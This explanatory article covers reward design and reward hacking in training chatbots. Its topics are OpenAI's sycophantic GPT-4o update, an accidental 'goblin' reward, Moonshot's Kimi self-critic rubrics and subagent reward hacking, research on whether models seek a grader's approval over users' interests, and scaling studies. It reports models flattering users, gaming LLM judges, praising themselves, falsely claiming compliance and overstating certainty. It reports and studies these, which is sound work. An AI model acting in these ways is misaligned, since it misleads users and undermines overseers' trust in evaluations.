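Companies that release chatbots train much larger models than most academic researchers can, and they see how millions of people use them, so their reports can reveal problems that small experiments miss, such as a behavior that appears in very few conversations. These reports are weaker evidence about causes, because a company changes many things between two versions of a product and seldom retrains a model to isolate the effect of one reward. Companies also choose which of their mistakes to describe.

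### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

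According to the longer account, OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Staff often test adjustments to the training separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and to the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

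OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one's influence even if the existing one is unchanged. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Primary signal | User ratings | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Flattery | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

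Training on the primary signal alone favours frank advice, and training on the average favours flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model favor flattery. Suppose frank advice scores 0.4 points higher than flattery, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.3. Frank advice would still lead by 0.1 points with either change alone, but flattery would lead by 0.2 with both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

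These causal claims are OpenAI's own, and it hedged them. It said the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. The explanation about ratings is plausible, since preference labels are known to favour agreement with the user. However, OpenAI published no results for a version trained without the new reward, and the later rollback removed all the changes at once. Neither account identifies the primary signal or gives the signals' weights.

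The two accounts also describe the ratings differently. The first says the cause was too much focus on short-term feedback and presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training. The second describes the reward based on those ratings as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release

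Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. None of the tests in its release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Because the update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, OpenAI could not tell from good ratings whether users were responding to better advice or to flattery. This resembles the simulations in which a training judge and a gold judge shared a weakness, except that here the weakness was in human feedback.

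Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

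In the two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.
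- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would let users choose between several default personalities.

The first of these addresses the decision that went wrong in April. The fourth is harder to carry out, because a rating arrives seconds after a response, but the results of bad advice may take months to appear, and the company may never learn of them.

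### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one of ChatGPT's optional personalities later led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and that of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

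Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. With Nerdy selected, ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness, which explained some of the difference.

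OpenAI's staff looked for a cause in the training by using Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the responses with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors.

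The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If they rose from 2 to 8 per cent of responses with the prompt, for example, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent without it. OpenAI thinks reused outputs can reinforce such a habit:

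1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses mention goblins.
2. The policy mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers include some of its responses in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts.
4. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins even more readily.

OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI understood the cause. GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex.

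This is better evidence about a reward's effects than the GPT-4o accounts, because OpenAI compared rewards for responses to the same task and tracked the habit during training. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because responses that used it were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI also reports how many datasets showed a higher reward, but not how much higher it was. Retraining a model without the Nerdy reward would be a more direct test.

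Wang and colleagues' experiments with CHERRL showed that a policy learns to exploit a deliberate bonus for particular words. OpenAI's account shows how such a bonus can arise by accident, and how the resulting habit can spread to responses that the reward never covered. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to investigate because a text search can count them, but no single word identifies a habit such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

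### How Kimi K2 judged its own responses

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives an unusually detailed description of a production reward for subjective tasks in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The launch post on Kimi's website gives writing a research report as an example of a task whose result a program cannot check. For such tasks, the model acts as both the policy, which Moonshot calls the actor, and the judge, which it calls the critic:

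1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains the model as a critic on a mixture of public and private preference data.
2. The actor writes several responses to a prompt.
3. The critic compares the responses in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
4. Training makes the better responses more likely.
5. Meanwhile, the actor also works on problems with verifiable answers, and Moonshot uses these responses and their results to keep updating the critic.

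Moonshot uses three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics apply widely and cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or commentary on the user's question. The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the response is good. The second rule addresses a problem seen in the *Writing-Zero* trial, where the policy praised itself. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but otherwise the critic may weigh them against its own judgement.

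The update for each response tries to reduce the expression

(r − mean − τ × log(p/p_old))²

where r is the reward, the mean is taken over the responses to the same prompt, and p/p_old is the factor by which the response's probability has changed. The expression is zero when that factor equals e^((r − mean)/τ). If a response scores 0.2 above the mean and τ is 0.1, the target is to make it e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Unlike GRPO, this rule does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters. Moonshot's description leaves out how the critic's ranking becomes a reward.

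Step 5 is meant to keep the critic's standards accurate as the policy changes. For example, if the actor writes two solutions to an equation and a program shows that only the first is right, the critic can learn to prefer the first. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement on subjective tasks too. It may help where quality depends on sound reasoning or correct facts, but a critic that gets better at finding algebra mistakes may not necessarily get better at judging a story's ending.

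*Kimi K2* gives no measurements comparing the critic with and without these updates. The closest evidence is that Whitehouse and colleagues' larger judge improved much more on checkable responses than on human preferences.

The method also avoids collecting fresh human labels, since the critic can judge the policy's current outputs. But because the actor and the critic are the same model, they may miss the same flaws, and LLM judges tend to favour their own output. This self-preference does less harm here than in comparisons with other models, because all the competing responses come from the actor.

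### What Moonshot concedes

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident, assertive responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may overstate its certainty. It attributes this to prescriptive rules that discourage disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", and to rubrics that reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The two prescriptive rules printed in the report do not mention hedging, so either Moonshot used further rules or the critic applied the printed ban on self-assessment more broadly than its wording requires.

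If a user asks whether a mole is dangerous, a critic with these rubrics might prefer "It is harmless" to "It is probably harmless, but a doctor should look at it if it changes", because the first answer is clearer and more decisive. A rule against padding and false modesty would then have removed a useful warning as well.

Moonshot does not report how often this happens, and the published evaluations of open-ended responses do not measure it. On Arena-Hard, K2 scored 85.0 per cent for creative writing and 54.5 per cent for hard prompts. An LLM judge gave these scores, and Liu and colleagues' much smaller policy scored even higher on creative writing by misleading an LLM judge. More reassuringly, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July 2025 on the LMSYS Arena, where users compare responses without knowing which models wrote them. That ranking, based on more than 3,000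 votes, suggests that people liked K2's responses, but voters may also prefer a confident answer to a suitably cautious one.

These results also do not show how much the self-critique reward contributed. K2 differs from its competitors in size, pretraining data and nearly everything else, and the report does not compare it with a version trained without the critic.

For other hard-to-check qualities, Moonshot used more specialised judges. One checks individual sentences for factual claims that the context does not support. For complex instructions, a program verifies requirements such as length, an LLM judge assesses the rest, and another check looks for responses that falsely claim to have done what the user asked. Such a claim could otherwise satisfy a judge that looks for signs of compliance.

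### From K2 to later Kimi models

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot extends the method from conversation to coding, search, and producing documents and other artefacts. Its generative reward models, which are LLM judges, assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and the appearance of the output. Where a program can check part of the work, the judges' scores supplement the verified reward, since working code can still be hard to read and a correct web page can still be ugly.

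Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, to reduce reward hacking and avoid overfitting the model to one set of preferences. A response that exploits one rubric may score poorly under another, much as an ensemble of reward models can expose a fault in one member. Using several rubrics helps less if the same judge applies them all and makes the same kind of mistake each time.

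*Kimi K2.5* describes one reward hack in more detail, although the reward concerned was a count rather than a judgement of quality. The model can act as an orchestrator that divides a task among several copies of a model, called subagents, which work in parallel. Left to itself, it tended to fall back on a single agent, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. The orchestrator could then earn more by creating many of them without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The full reward therefore has three parts:

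reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the result

The second part discourages subtasks that don't finish, but an orchestrator could still earn it by creating trivial ones that are certain to finish. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded. The same approach could work for other rewards that are useful early but easy to exploit later, provided the remaining reward is reliable.

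Limiting response length also had side effects. K2's training cut off and penalised responses that exceeded a budget for their type of task, because longer answers outside reasoning tasks often weren't worth the extra length. *Kimi K2.5* reports that models trained under rigid budgets tended to cut their reasoning short even when they were later allowed longer responses. To address this, Moonshot alternates between periods of training with and without the limit. On an earlier reasoning model, this shortened outputs by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of performance.

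*Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, again lists reinforcement learning on general tasks among the highlights of the model's training.

### Rewards at other companies

DeepSeek was more wary of learned judges. It cited reward hacking as a reason for not using learned reward models to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1 that learned from checkable tasks. It did use reward models for helpfulness and safety in R1's last stage, but later reported limiting them to the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on Moonshot's rubrics, therefore goes too far in claiming that DeepSeek avoided LLM evaluation at every stage of R1's post-training because of reward hacking.

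Alibaba combined three kinds of reward to train Qwen3 in 2025. Rule-based checks scored responses where possible, an LLM judge compared others with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored those without a reference answer. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions both verifiable rewards and generative rewards from models.

Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces many human labels with written principles. In the version published in 2022, a language model was given two responses and a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one, and picked the response that fitted the principle better. Anthropic used these choices as preference labels to train a reward model, together with human labels for helpfulness. In 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models use a much longer constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

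Constitutions and rubrics both give the judge criteria for scoring answers, but rubrics are usually more detailed. A principle such as "be honest" applies to nearly every request but leaves the judge to decide what honesty requires in each case. A rubric can state that a correct answer names a particular drug, but someone has to write a new rubric for the next question. Moonshot's core rubrics are closer to a constitution, while the rubrics its staff write for particular kinds of request are more specific. The companies' descriptions cannot show which approach works best, because their models, data and tests all differ.

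### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

As long as a grader rewards what users want, a model that has learned to seek the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that serves its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by training the model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about the grader's preferences, then observing whether its behaviour changes.

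OpenAI's alignment blog explains why instilling a single new belief in a model is not enough to show that it is trying to please its grader. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and the model starts using them. It may be doing so to please the grader, because it inferred that users like list comprehensions, or simply because the documents mentioned them. The researchers therefore create a conflict in which the grader favours one thing and the user, or OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite. If the model still follows the grader's supposed preference, the other explanations become less likely.

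A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, can also reveal an attempt to exploit a grader. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If they did, a policy could earn a higher reward by making its reasoning look honest while still exploiting the grader in its answer. The graders cannot use the reasoning to catch an exploit during training, but researchers can still read it afterwards. Hiding the reasoning from graders gives only partial protection, because rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, including reasoning that does not mention the exploit.

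## Measurements of whether gains continue with more training

A developer can try to improve a policy by training it for more steps, starting from a larger model, using a judge that is larger or reasons for longer, or collecting more preference labels. One of these may help even if the others don't. The table shows which of these factors the main studies of subjective tasks varied.

| Study | Training steps | Policy size | Judge | Preference labels |
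|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Varied | Two sizes | Size | Varied |
| Liu and colleagues | Varied | – | Size and reasoning | – |
| Raychev and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Size and reasoning | – |
| Aouad and colleagues | No training | – | Size | Varied |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Varied | Varied | Same size as the policy | None used |

Gains from adding preference labels are the most predictable. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, they grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. The best measurements of gains from more training steps come from tasks whose answers can be checked.

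### Compute curves on checkable tasks

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

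R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The table uses the invented values R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

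| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 |
| 5,000 | 0.450 |
| 20,000 | 0.540 |
| 50,000 | 0.573 |
| 100,000 | 0.586 |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. A curve that has begun to flatten is easier to predict than one that is still steep. In the invented example, the second 50,000 hours add only 0.013, which is less than the ±0.02 margin the researchers estimated for the ceiling from three repeated runs.

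The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses also raised it, but they slowed early progress, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected them. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks even while they kept improving on held-out problems from the training dataset.

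*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run levels off. It therefore uses a log-linear fit, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the reward. In April 2026, Meta reported log-linear growth for its Muse Spark model on the training data, which doesn't show how well the gains generalised.

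Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and sigmoid formulas. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in one run and on mathematics and code in another. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the mixed run levelled off in line with the sigmoid. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning, even though programs can also check answers to those tasks.

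### Training compute and inference compute

Developers can also improve results by letting a trained model reason for longer, which uses more inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 10,000 improves results about as much as multiplying inference compute by 100.

Ord, of the University of Oxford, took the estimate from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added roughly half as much accuracy, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart that included o3,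 the next model, shows accuracy rising from 26 to 88 per cent with 10,000 times more training compute.

Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning would end after another one or two tenfold increases.

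In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI accepts that inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it advises caution about the figure of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. This objection is only partly right, since Ord also used a version of the o1 chart that showed relative amounts of compute.

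Epoch AI's objection about algorithms is stronger. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks, although at a much smaller scale than o1. The exchange rate Ord found may therefore describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025 better than reinforcement learning in general. Epoch AI also notes that training can let a model do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of extra inference, and that the inference cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

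Ord's estimate comes mainly from mathematics tasks and may not apply to writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without reasoning. Reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but much less than on mathematics. For writing tasks such as cover letters, extra inference may therefore be a poorer substitute for training.

### Larger policies and judges on subjective tasks

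No study published by early October 2026 appears to have fitted a curve of quality against training compute on tasks without checkable answers. The closest is a formula by Raychev and colleagues that relates the best gold ratings their creative-writing policies reached to the sizes of the policy and the judge.

| Type of judge | Elo points per doubling of policy size | Elo points per doubling of judge size |
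|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 176 | 136 |
| Reasons first | 119 | 116 |

The formula accounts for 95.2 per cent of the variation among 16 combinations of policy and judge, but the researchers fitted and checked it on the same 16. They warn that it doesn't predict the gain from another doubling or show how to divide a compute budget. Individual results also depart from it. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, for example, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a rating about 50 points lower than an 8-billion-parameter one did.

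An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), found that larger policies gained less from reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that more data and compute soon brought only limited benefits. The smaller gains are compatible with Raychev and colleagues' formula, which compares policies after training, because a larger policy that starts better can gain less and still finish better.

Adding prompts can lower performance, as it did in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent.

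### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that creative writing continued to improve past 1,000 training steps. The method assumes that a model can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one. In a test of this assumption, Qwen3 models compared several of their own stories and picked the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single samples, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

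In the main experiments, the policy was an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the judge was a frozen copy of it from before training:

1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.
3. Every 100 steps, the algorithm adds a criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half.

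Suppose there are three criteria and a story has seven rivals. If it beats six of them on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and five on the other, its reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 5/7 = 0.71.

The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps after training policies on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. The method adds a criterion at that point, which changes the target before the policy over-optimises it.

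The table separates the effect of pairwise judging from the effect of changing criteria. It gives win rates against the starting model on FictionBench, a set of story prompts, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, stories scored separately | 57.5% |
| The same, with random criteria left out | 65.7% |
| Changing criteria, stories scored separately | 55.7% |
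| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Changing criteria, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Pairwise judging brought most of the improvement. Changing the criteria added 4.3 points on this test, and the fixed rubric with pairwise judging scored slightly higher on another writing benchmark (82.0 against 80.9). But on HealthBench, changing the criteria alone gave a gain of 13.4 per cent over the starting model, and adding pairwise judging raised it only to 14.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to medical criteria, such as whether a reply lists side effects, being easier to judge one response at a time.

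According to the conference summary of *Rubric Curriculum RL*, baseline methods plateau or collapse within a few hundred steps. Over five runs, the average win rate with the fixed rubric and separate scores levelled off between 55 and 65 per cent, while the full method reached about 75 per cent by step 1,300. However, the curriculum adds one of its 13 criteria every 100 steps and the last at step 1,200, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy keeps improving after all the criteria have been added.

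A late rise can also be misleading, as it was for Liu and colleagues' policy, which learned to fool its judges. That is less likely here, because the three expert annotators preferred the trained policy's story to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time. They did not compare it with the policies trained on a fixed rubric, so the only evidence that changing the criteria works better is the judgements of language models.

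The size of the improvement depended on which of those models judged it. On another benchmark, the trained policy's win rate against the starting model was 69.3 per cent when judged by GPT-5.2, 65.4 per cent by DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2 per cent by Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude graded the stories against a rubric instead, the trained policy scored slightly lower than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8).

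Larger models gained more from the method, with the win rate over the starting model rising from 54.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 per cent at 14 billion. Because each judge was a copy of the starting policy, this experiment can't separate the benefit of a larger policy from that of a larger judge. A larger policy alone does little to prevent reward hacking, since Mahmoud and colleagues' larger policies also exploited a weak rubric grader.

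### The computing cost of judging

According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference compute because the policy has to write many responses to each prompt. Checking a mathematical answer adds almost no compute, and running a reward model adds a little. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the same mathematics problems with each kind of reward. Training took 2.6 hours with a program checking the answers and 3.0 hours with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

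A reasoning judge can use as much compute as the policy or more. If the policy generates eight stories of 1,000 tokens each, and a judge of the same size generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each story, the judge generates as many tokens as the policy and also has to process the stories. Liu and colleagues' high-effort judge generated about 1,000 tokens per response.

Pairwise judging makes the cost grow with the square of the group size, because n responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

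| Responses per prompt | Separate scores | Pairs | Pairs × 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 364 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 1,560 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 26,208 |

The last column applies when the judge compares every pair on each of the 13 criteria separately, as in the final stage of *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Its researchers suggest a tournament that pairs responses with similar records, so that the number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n for n responses. For 64 responses, that would mean about 384 comparisons per criterion instead of 2,016, ignoring constant factors. They did not test how much this would reduce quality.

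### Whether training on checkable tasks improves other tasks

If training on mathematics also made a model better at conversation, developers could avoid some difficulties of judged rewards. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the prompts and the reward separately. They trained a Qwen3 base model with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, and its accuracy on MATH-500.

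| Prompts | Reward | Conversation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.3% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | Program | 29.9% | 79.8% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3% | 78.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer-checking model | 35.1% | 77.6% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 47.8% | 78.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Training on checked mathematics raised conversation scores by 25.6 points, less than half the 56.9-point gain from training on chat. More checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, another model of the same size, scored only 30.3 per cent on conversation after training on 230,000 questions from many subjects. Chat training, however, improved MATH-500 scores nearly as much as mathematics training did.

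Some of the 25.6 points probably came from learning to give a complete, orderly answer, since the policy started as a base model that hardly worked as a chatbot. A model already trained for conversation would probably gain less. The win rates also depend on the judge, which was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the win rates were only 8.9 per cent for the mathematics-trained policy and 21.9 per cent for the chat-trained policy, although their order was the same.

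Conversation scores rose from 34.8 per cent with 1,000 chat training prompts to 46.4 per cent with 3,000 and 61.2 per cent with 5,000. The runs with more prompts also had more updates, so the effects of more data and longer training can't be separated. The longest of these runs had 60 rounds of sampling, which may be too few for over-optimisation to appear.

Training on checkable tasks can also undo some of the improvement in conversation. When Yin and colleagues continued training the chat policy on mathematics, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 61.2 to 52.2 per cent. Training on a mixture of mathematics and chat, with the reward model scoring both, gave a win rate of 54.0 per cent.

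Transfer also varies between base models. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many tasks outside mathematics moved in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that training makes some of a model's existing reasoning strategies more common and others rarer, so it helps with another task only if that task needs the strategies that became more common. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. A similar loss of variety could do more harm in fiction, which the experiment did not test.

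### Cheap repeated attempts

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued in June 2026 that being able to repeat attempts easily matters as much as being able to check the results. Some tasks are easy to check but too slow or expensive to repeat. A policy can attempt a mathematics problem 16 times in minutes, but it can't open 16 shops and wait three years to see which ones made a profit before it updates its parameters.

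Repeated attempts are especially useful when success is rare. Before training, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model was right in 3.8 per cent of single attempts on BoxNet, a planning task, but solved 34.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it was right in 9.9 per cent of single attempts. A developer training directly on such a task could use a program to pick out the rare successes and reinforce them.

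Creative writing provides the main evidence that being able to repeat a task many times matters less than having a good reward. Stories are easy to generate, and a policy can write thousands in a day. But in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, training with a fixed rubric and a separate score for each story stopped producing gains within a few hundred steps, even though the reward kept rising. If a judge has exploitable errors, more attempts also give the policy more chances to find them. Better comparisons and changing criteria let the same policy benefit from many more attempts, which suggests that reward quality was the limiting factor for short stories. A research project that takes months is hard to repeat, and its result may also be hard to judge, so making repetition easier would solve only part of the problem.
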